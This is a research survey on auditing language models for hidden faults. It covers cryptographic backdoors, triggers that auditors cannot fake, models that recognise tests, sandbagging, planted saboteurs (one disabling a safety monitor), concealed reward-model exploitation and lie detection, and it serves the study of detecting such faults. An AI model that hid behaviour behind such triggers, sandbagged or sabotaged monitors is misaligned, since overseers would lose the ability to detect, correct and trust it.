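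*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, which means they may fail to certify a true claim, though they never certify a false one. The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle for language models, as it is in black-box audits. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore recommends verifying claims only over sets of inputs with a compact description, such as a formal grammar.

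### What separates the two groups

| Problem | Source of the instances | What counts as success | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (simplex method) | Business and engineering | Exact optimum | Fast |
| Industrial satisfiability | Designs made in parts | Exact answer | Often fast, even with millions of variables |
| Training networks | Mostly natural data | Low enough error | Routine |
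| Verifying networks | Training, mostly on images | Proof for a whole region | Works on small networks and small regions |
| Random satisfiability near the threshold | Chance | Exact answer | Slow with hundreds of variables |
| Breaking ciphers | Designers who discard weak ones | The key | Infeasible |

The easier problems have instances with exploitable structure, a lenient standard of success, or both. An adversary can remove the structure, but randomly generated instances can also lack it, as random satisfiability shows. To argue that trained networks are not hard instances, one therefore needs a reason to think that training leaves structure an auditor can use, beyond the fact that nobody designed them to be hard to audit.

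*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) offers part of a reason. Fortnow treats a language model as a program that efficiently calculates the probability of each next piece of text, and asks what it could learn from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has 1,000, only 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings ever occur. A perfect model could therefore encode each string in 872 fewer bits than a model that assumes coin tosses. Fortnow proves that no efficient model can gain any noticeable part of this saving, and that any efficient model that does as well as the coin-toss model must be almost identical to it.

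His blog post about the paper, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), compares this to treating a coin flip as random because the physics is too complicated to work out. On this account, machine learning succeeds by learning the regularities that an efficient program can use and assigning probabilities to everything else, rather than by solving hard problems. This makes ordinary training less likely to fill a network with cryptographic machinery, which would not help it predict anything it could learn from its data.

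However, Fortnow's theorem concerns the probabilities that a model produces, and a network can compute simple probabilities in a complicated way. ARC's researchers failed to untangle a 432-weight network that had learned only to find the second-largest number in a list. Fortnow also notes that training a leading model often takes months and hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments, while running it takes seconds or minutes. An auditor may therefore have far too little time, data or computing power to recover the structure that a model learns in training.

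### Who or what picks the network

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks that people often confuse two reasons why expecting the worst can be reasonable. One is that something is optimising against you. If ten people check a misaligned AI system's proposed actions for hidden dangers, the system will look for an action whose danger all ten will miss, and it doesn't help that such actions are rare. The other is that most of the possibilities are bad, even though nothing is working against you. Some researchers argue that training has more ways to produce a deceptive model than an honest one. If they are wrong and half of the models that training could produce are safe, the developer has an even chance of getting a safe one.

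Suppose a training process could produce 100,000 networks, each equally likely. Of these, 90,000 are harmless, 9,900 have a hidden behaviour that an audit would find, and 100 have one that it would miss. An honest developer who trains a single network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting one of those 100, while a dishonest supplier who can identify them will deliver one every time.

Suppose the honest developer discards every network that fails the audit and trains another. The chance that an accepted network has a hidden behaviour is then 100 in 90,100, or about 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without an audit. But every faulty network that remains is one the audit can't detect. Although nobody intended it, this process resembles the way cryptographers arrive at strong ciphers. It would be more like an attack if the developer used the audit's results as a training signal, because gradient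 descent would then move towards weights that pass, either because they are harmless or because they are difficult to read.

Results from the verification competition give some idea of how much deliberate selection matters. The simplest entrant, SuperSimple, searches for violations with a standard gradient-based method. It found all 662 violations on small networks that classify sentences, and 126 of the 127 that the best tools found on image classifiers with up to 1.1 million parameters. Another set of tests included violations that researchers had hidden from this type of search. SuperSimple found none of those, while the winning tool found 45.

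These tests used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a method's record on faults that arise by themselves is a poor guide to how well it finds faults deliberately hidden from it. It also shows that a fault hidden from one method may not be hidden from a better one. Something similar happened with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units could be either on or off. On a set of checks that included these rewritten networks, the top two tools solved everything, while the third solved 78 per cent. Obfuscation in the cryptographic sense would have defeated all of them, if the assumptions behind it hold.

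A model that tries to avoid detection has less power than a dishonest supplier. It can choose its answers, but it can influence its weights only by behaving in ways that affect how training changes them. It can't replace part of itself with an obfuscated circuit. This could change if developers let models write the code or the data that train their successors. A misaligned model with control over a training run could in principle do whatever a dishonest supplier can. AI coding tools can already do difficult work in this area. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool in second place, Vibecheck, was built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

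### Whether training could produce a cryptographic trigger

The most direct argument that trained networks are easy instances is that gradient descent can't learn cryptographic functions. Fortnow cites a theorem by Kearns and Valiant that an algorithm able to learn circuits in general would break cryptography. In his example, a model is trained on strings that each consist of a message encrypted with the same secret key, followed by the original message. If the model's weights contained the key, it could decrypt each message and predict the second half of the string perfectly. Such weights exist, and a network that used them would be small and fast, but no efficient training method could find them from the examples, because doing so would break the cipher.

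The same reasoning applies to a rule for recognising triggers, and it fits Kaneko's finding that models could not learn the rule with secret weights. A network produced by ordinary training should therefore not contain the kind of backdoor the strongest theorems describe, unless somebody inserted it by other means.

The argument covers only rules that a model has to learn from examples. A capable language model has been trained on descriptions of many cryptographic methods and, as Fortnow says, can reason step by step or write and run code. It could also make its behaviour depend on an input that is easy to recognise but hard for an auditor to produce, such as the two large primes whose product is a particular 600-digit number. A model that misbehaved only when given those primes would behave well in every test that an auditor could run.

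A real model would be more likely to wait for a less exotic trigger, such as a valid digital signature or months of consistent news from after its training. An auditor would find these difficult or impossible to fake. The model would not need to see the trigger in training, because it could infer that no test would contain it. Ordinary training would not remove the behaviour, because the behaviour never occurs during training.

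This reply is strong against auditors who rely on testing or on searching for inputs. It is less clear how well it holds against an auditor with access to the weights, who may be able to read a condition even if it is impossible to satisfy. If the model represents "this is not a test" somewhere in its activations, the auditor could try to switch that representation on without producing the evidence for it. In the theorems about obfuscated circuits, the auditor can't do this because the circuit hides where the check takes place. Nobody has shown that training hides it in the same way. But the model might not store a fixed condition. It might instead reason about each situation separately, and the auditor would then have to predict what evidence would lead it to conclude that it is not being tested.

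### Models that recognise tests

Since 2025, developers have reported that their models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Developers have also reported signs that the reasoning their models write out before answering is becoming less reliable for monitoring them.

Gradient descent is not designed to deceive anyone, which is a common reason for optimism. These findings weaken that reason, because gradient descent has still produced models that behave differently when someone seems to be checking. An auditor can therefore no longer treat test results as a fair sample of what a model does in use. If models get better at distinguishing tests from real use as they become more capable, running more tests of the same kind won't solve the problem.

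Audits that fail because models recognise tests or write less informative reasoning don't show that trained networks are hard instances in the sense of the theorems. A computational hardness claim is about how much work it takes to extract information that the auditor already has, and these are mostly failures to create a realistic situation or to keep a convenient source of evidence. Researchers often learned that models had recognised a test because the models wrote that they had. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a single vector made the tests informative again. However, the known cases are the ones that were easy enough to notice. Less informative reasoning removes the easiest way to notice such cases, which makes it harder to learn how many others there are.

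### Observations that would settle the matter

Measuring how the computation needed for an audit grows with network size would be more useful than collecting further examples of success or failure. Researchers could train networks of increasing size with the same recipe and the same hidden behaviour, then record how much computation it takes to find that behaviour. If the computation grows with the square of the size, a network ten times larger needs a hundred times as much, which is demanding but possible. If it doubles with every few hundred extra units, the method will fail on networks well below the size of a commercial model. The verification results on wider networks are a small start, and the trends they show differ between tasks.

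Evidence could also come from networks that developers train to pass a particular audit. If another tool could still find the hidden behaviour with a little more work, that would support the view that training leaves usable structure even when it is aimed at passing an audit. If a few rounds of this training defeated every known tool, and each new tool took far more work than the last, trained networks would start to look as hard to analyse as ciphers.

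Another comparison could have two teams audit the same models, one with only the finished weights and the other also with the training data and intermediate versions. If the first team kept missing behaviours that the second found, even when given more computation, this would suggest that the information is in the weights but takes too much computation to extract.

The clearest evidence for hardness would be a behaviour that nobody planted, that thorough audits missed, and that was discovered only in use. Researchers would then know the trigger and could ask whether any practical method would have found it without that knowledge. One such failure might only mean that the auditors used the wrong tool. Several failures for which researchers could find no such method, even in hindsight, would be hard to reconcile with the claim that trained networks are benign. If researchers repeatedly did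 find a method in hindsight, and it then worked on new models, that would support the claim, at least for models of similar ability. It would be weaker evidence about more capable models, because a model that can't yet identify facts an auditor would struggle to fake can't hold back a behaviour until those facts appear.

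## What auditing experiments have found

Researchers can score an audit only if they know what there was to find. They therefore train a model to have a particular fault, then ask people or AI agents to look for it without telling them what it is. They call such a model a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. Most of the evidence about how well audits work comes from models with planted faults.

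### Hidden answers and hidden objectives

In an early experiment, the hidden item was the right answer. Mallen and Belrose's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied "quirky" models, which sometimes give wrong answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the right answers from the activations even when the models answered wrongly. The experiment is an average-case version of ELK because it tests a method on real trained models. The builder-breaker game is stricter, since one plausible scenario in which the probe fails would be enough to reject it.

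Later experiments used models trained to keep secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, but both black-box and interpretability methods recovered it. Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One model, for example, writes replies that suit a female user but claims not to know the user's gender. Prefill attacks worked best in every setting. In these attacks, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model finish it, which requires no access to the activations.

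In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic hid an objective instead of a fact. They used the model that Lindsey and colleagues also studied, which exploits biases in reward models. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks's team made it. The team started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained it on invented documents about 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. The resulting model also tried to get high scores from reward models in situations outside its training.

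Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Their methods included questioning the model, searching its training data and using sparse autoencoders. The result shows that an audit can find a hidden objective, but four attempts are too few to show reliably how often audits succeed. If each team had only a 50 per cent chance, at least three would succeed about 31 per cent of the time. The training data also contained documents that explicitly described the biases, and auditors would be unlikely to find such a clue to a fault that nobody had planted.

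### Auditing agents and their tools

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because people can't audit a model again once they know what was hidden in it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) used AI agents instead in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench lets researchers compare the tools such an agent might use. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of its 14 habits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some copies learned the habit from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, producing 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

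The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It can chat with the model under audit and usually has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
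| Prefills, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the agent removes the chat format and the model continues a passage of text. With the next tool, the model writes the *user's* next message instead of a reply. This helped the agent identify a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, which the agent rarely managed by chatting alone. The users the model invented said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

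These tools helped the agent only when the second model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

Useful evidence did not always improve the audit either. Agents given Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them used their questions to test ideas from the reports. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents followed up these admissions. One model cheats at impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable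 agent might avoid such mistakes with the same tools.

A model's training mattered as much as the choice of tool. The agent did best on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, succeeding in 51.3 per cent of runs, averaged over the tools. On these models, five white-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2 per cent. No tool raised that group's success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above chat alone, and most lowered it.

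Ten guesses per run is generous. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behavior, so an agent is never wrong to suspect one.

### Telling faulty models from harmless ones

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included harmless models. A model is *sandbagging* when it hides its true ability on a test, for instance so that evaluators underestimate how dangerous it is. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

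A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to sort the models. They could read test transcripts, try different prompts, examine activations and compare the models with a weaker one they knew was harmless. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. Coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

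The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, including the probabilities that model gave to different answers. The sandbaggers' mistakes therefore looked like those of a model that lacked the ability. Linear probes did indicate deception in one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered the probes.

Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to measure ability can train every model on a correct example and test it again without knowing which ones are sandbagging, much as some defences remove a backdoor without detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that reasons about when to underperform.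 They do not estimate a general success rate because they had only one blue team and a few models.

### Asking a model to be honest

An auditor could learn a great deal by asking a model about its faults if it answered truthfully. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tested ways to make models answer truthfully in five settings. Two used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, which, for example, answers some multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose. The other three used models trained to be dishonest: Marks's model, a password-locked model, and one that follows instructions in a simple cipher but denies it. The methods could use labelled examples from elsewhere but none from the five settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers.

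Before any treatment, the models answered honestly 27 per cent of the time. The best training method raised the rate to 52 per cent by using unrelated examples in which a model admits to deceptive instructions or earlier lies. Adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Training on other kinds of data helped much less, so the models were not simply forgetting how to lie. Marks's model improved least, reaching 36 per cent with honesty training and 10 per cent with prompting alone.

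The team also tested lie detectors. Asking a model whether its own statements were true scored 0.82, meaning the model rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement 82 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best method scored 0.88. Probes, steering and adding random noise to the activations all did worse than simple prompting and training. In other experiments published by Anthropic, specially trained lie detectors sometimes barely beat a prompted model.

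All this assumes that the models know their statements are false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many model organisms don't meet this requirement. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models and, in most cases, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. When a detector misses such a "lie", there may have been no lie to detect. The team also built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed.

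Wang, Treutlein and colleagues discuss this problem for their password-locked model. When they had it write the user's next message, the imagined user objected to 77 per cent of its wrong solutions, but also to 40 per cent of its right ones. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the model could distinguish its wrong solutions from its right ones.

### Traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, made using other researchers' methods. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others had been trained to give bad advice, hide a secret word or prefer cats.

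The method requires a copy of the model from before the planting. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts, computed the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five positions, and averaged the differences across texts. Averaging mostly cancels whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose training shifts an activation by 0.1 on every text, while the rest of the difference varies with a standard deviation of 1. The shift would be undetectable in a single text, but over 10,000 texts the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.01, a tenth of the shift.

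They then used existing tools to translate the average difference into words. They also added the difference to the activations to see how the model's replies changed. One model had acquired its preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its difference vector translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about cats and coffee.

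An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject of the training in 91 per cent of cases after asking each version of the model five questions. An agent without it did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions. Both agents were less successful at identifying exact details. On a five-grade scale, the first agent earned one of the top two grades for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

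The random texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, so the agent could learn what the training was about without finding a trigger. In the cryptographic theorems, the backdoor leaves no such clue. Minder and colleagues think the clue comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can do slightly better on them by becoming a little more likely to mention cakes in any context. When the researchers removed the shift, the models did worse on the training documents, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text.

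Mixing in even one unrelated text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, though some models also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A hidden behaviour that arose during such training might therefore be much harder to detect from these traces, and success on narrowly trained models may overstate how well auditors would do on other models.

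In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless habits in models. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often with every method. Four interpretability methods still gave very different results depending on how the model had been trained. The most realistic training method, which worked the habit into data from the model's original training, often made the habit harder to identify. Habits that a model learned by imitating another model's replies were generally much harder still.

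Crude training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general ability and made their written reasoning unlike the base model's. The researchers retrained them by a gentler method and tried to recover the rule with the logit lens, which shows the words that a model's intermediate activations favour. The more a model's general ability improved, the more the lens tended to help. Among 19 models trained with the recipes from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those with better general knowledge tended to be easier to read. Researchers therefore cannot correct a benchmark's results by simply assuming that planted behaviours are too easy to find.

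### Audits of released models

Developers also audit models that have no planted behaviours, and publish results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany a new model. One of Bricken and colleagues' agents, which Anthropic developed for its audit of Claude 4, found behaviours that the system card describes, including a tendency for conversations to drift into spiritual themes. But nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's faults, so we can't tell what share the audit found.

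In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's release audit on models with deliberately planted faults. They trained five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three to sabotage work at Anthropic and two to be harmless. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur changed the monitor so that it no longer detected anything. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

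Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of simulated tasks. A researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly. The automated audit on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall report left out the other two, whose average scores did not stand out because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found these two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

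Even the successful audit missed some evidence. One saboteur continued the words "The next time I'm deployed" by writing that it planned to insert backdoors, but the auditor did not find this during the game. The audit is still good evidence that Anthropic would notice a current model that openly sabotaged its work, but much weaker evidence about a model that hides its sabotage or recognises tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did in an earlier audit.

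In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their alignment tests on each other's public models, partly because auditors from different companies may have different blind spots. Some faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, also show up in ordinary use. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. We can't call these failures of earlier audits without knowing what each developer had looked for and found.

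Outside auditors with a model's weights can compare it with other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared set of features on four known models, used it to describe a fifth, and examined what it failed to describe. When they planted an objective such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, it ranked first among the leftover features in all six runs. In Qwen-2.5, a released model, the leftovers included features for political text about emergency powers and restrictions on the media, and strengthening these features changed how the model wrote about law and order. There was no known fault to check this finding against, so it shows only that Qwen differs from the four models on these topics.

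### How far the results carry over

The experiments differ too much for a single success rate to summarise them.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | How it got there | Auditors' access | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Exploiting reward models' biases | Documents, then training to exploit and conceal | Chat, training data and sparse autoencoders among the methods | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | One team failed |
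| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 unwanted habits | Documents or conversations, then training against confession | Chat and one extra tool | 58% with the best tool | 35.5% with chat alone |
| Taylor and colleagues | Doing badly on tests | Imitation of a weaker model | Transcripts, activations and, later, training | 1 of 5 models correct, then 2 of 5 | 2.5 of 5 by guessing |
| Wang and colleagues | Dishonest answers | Special training in three of five settings | The model, but no labelled examples from the settings | 65% honest | 27% without treatment |
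| Minder and colleagues | Narrow subjects and habits | Training on a single subject | Activations before and after, and five questions | 91% for the broad subject | 39% with 50 questions and no activations |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | Examples of sabotage | About 2,100 transcripts and two hours | 5 of 5 models correct | 1 of 3 saboteurs found by the agent alone |

These figures estimate how well auditors find behaviours that researchers know how to plant. Applying them to other behaviours is risky, because success on AuditBench depended heavily on the method researchers used to plant a given behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types of model, since nobody knows which type will best resemble future models.

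Faults from ordinary training would be a better guide. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to users with harmful aims, and the best honesty method worked well on these answers. But the researchers already knew about this fault and tested only questions where it appeared. Any collection of known faults also leaves out those that every audit has missed.

None of these experiments can show whether trained networks are benign cases. Minder's agents may have succeeded because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. The blue team in the sandbagging game failed on models that recovered their full ability after one training example, so its failure is not evidence that finding the ability takes an infeasible amount of computation. Researchers also plant the behaviours by training on examples or documents, so a trigger rule that gradient descent can't learn, such as the one with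 secret weights in Kaneko's experiment, would never get into the models. Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would therefore not show that auditors could find such a trigger if someone inserted it another way.

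## How reliable an audit has to be

An audit that finds most planted faults may still leave more risk than a model's owner can accept. How reliable the audit has to be depends on how often people will use the model and how much harm one failure would do. A bank can absorb a few bad loans, but if a single failure would be catastrophic, even a tiny chance of failure per use may be too high.

### A million tests without a failure

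Suppose an auditor runs a loan model on a million random applications and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each application, the chance that it passes all million is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, or roughly e^(−1,000,000*p*). This drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in a million. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. A rate close to that limit would still cause about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

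After *m* tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*m*. To be that confident of fewer than one failure per billion uses on average, the auditor would need three billion tests without a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. With that many messages, a failure rate of one in a million would mean over 2,500 failures a day.

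The limit holds only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose a fault has a trigger that appears in one in ten million test inputs. A million tests then have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If the trigger appears in one in a hundred real uses, a billion uses will produce ten million failures that the auditor's calculation did not predict.

### A good average and a bad gap

A high detection rate can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm and is run on 1,000 models, 100 of which hide something.

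| Audit | Faulty models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Risk among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches 90% of faulty models | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Catches 20% of faulty models | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |

The same audit could produce both of the last two rows. Suppose researchers test it on 100 faulty models, 95 with faults that are easy to find and 5 with a more dangerous kind. If it catches 89 of the first group and 1 of the second, it catches 90 per cent overall but only 20 per cent of the dangerous kind. If the faulty models that developers produce are mostly of that kind, passing the audit lowers the risk only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

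False alarms would increase the share of faulty models among those that pass. If the audit in the second row also rejected half of the harmless models, 10 of the 460 that passed would be faulty, or 2.2 per cent. Auditors can't yet fill in such a table for a commercial model, because nobody knows what share of real models have a hidden fault, and measured detection rates depend heavily on how researchers planted the fault.

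### Limits of black-box testing

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies triggers that are rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that is hardly ever tested in snow but is bought by someone who lives in a snowy region.

The preprint compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless it meets the trigger. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of real uses that do, and *L* the extra harm in each of those uses, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor runs *m* random tests and estimates the average harm in real use. For at least one of the two models, the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

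(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

In the million-test example, with *L* = 1, this is about 0.23 percentage points. The two models' true failure rates are 0 and 1 per cent, so the error is more than a fifth of the difference between them. The tests probably contain no trigger, and without one the two models give the same answers.

An auditor could instead choose each test after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random, because every new input then has the same chance ε of being a trigger. But the bound in this case is only (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 2 in 100 million in the example. Randomly scattered triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so missing them matters very little.

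The preprint uses a secret key to construct triggers that are common in use but that an efficient black-box auditor has almost no chance of producing. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if a one-way function turns the second part into the first. Only someone with the key can reverse this function, which lets them make every real input a trigger.

This works only if the auditor can't compute the function. Otherwise they could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and submit the pair. But if the auditor can't compute the function, a long random password would defeat a black-box auditor just as well, without a cryptographic assumption. The theorem therefore adds little to the black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which customers who have seen triggers still can't make new ones.

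Srivastava also claims that white-box auditors can overcome these limits with a probe that detects the trigger inside the model. This is the weakest part of the preprint. The auditor must already have such a probe, know how accurate it is and have samples from real use. The formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes is also wrong in general. Suppose the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, and the trigger appears in 1 per cent of inputs and always causes a failure. The true failure rate is 1 per cent, but the formula gives about −0.8 per cent.

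The first bound is sound, but it relies on the strong assumptions that the unsafe model gives no sign of its fault in any ordinary answer and that the auditor has no idea what the trigger might be. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The bounds do show that passing every test is weak evidence against rare triggers unless the auditor has some other reason to think that the tests resemble real use.

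### Estimating failures too rare to see

Auditors might be able to estimate the probability of a failure they have never observed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to do this on transformers with one, two or four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens (words or word fragments) and asked how often the model would rank each one as the most likely to come next.

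The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The methods they were testing were limited to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the target token.

One family of methods, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a certain output only when two particular positions in the input both contain the word "red", and each does so independently one time in 1,000. The true probability of the output is one in a million. If the auditor draws inputs in which each position contains "red" half the time, a quarter of the samples produce the output. These inputs are 250,000 times more common than in the original distribution, so the auditor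 counts each one as 1/250,000. The estimate is a quarter of 1/250,000, or one in a million.

The other family, *activation extrapolation*, fits a simple description to the model's activations and uses it to estimate what happens in rare cases. The best version splits the final activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts have an unusual value, and each value occurs in one run in 1,000. In the original runs, the auditor would see each value about 65 times but probably never both together. In the artificial runs, both occur together about 4,300 times, which gives an estimate of one in a million. This is correct if the two parts are independent.

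In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and the best methods in both families beat ordinary sampling. According to the paper, more advanced sampling methods might have done even better, but ARC did not try them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

That interest arises because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256 for the probability of that output.

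*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. An auditor would struggle to fake convincing news from that year, but could fill in details such as the president's name at random, and some very rare combination would lead the model to that conclusion. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. An estimator that reads the model's internals could discover this even if no sample activates all three. The auditor would then only have to describe a range of inputs that includes the trigger, rather than find the trigger itself.

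The tested methods are still far from this. The extrapolation method uses only the final layer, and in all the experiments the tokens in each input were independent. A developer worried about a single output token could also just block it. Hilton agrees that a practical method would have to cover long interactions in which a model may run programs, and calls this "scarily ambitious". His team has since turned to networks with random weights, where its mechanistic estimators can already beat sampling.

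### Later progress

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the earlier study's models and inputs. That study had adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, which would be a dangerous mistake in a safety audit.

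Their own method moves activations towards ones that would produce the target token and estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance, the overall probability is one in a billion. This method often beat the older extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to estimate too high. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophe may therefore prefer the older method, even though it is often less accurate.

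Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so other researchers study rare answers to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

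Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They used steering vectors to make a model more likely to give harmful answers, then corrected for the change, as in importance sampling. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

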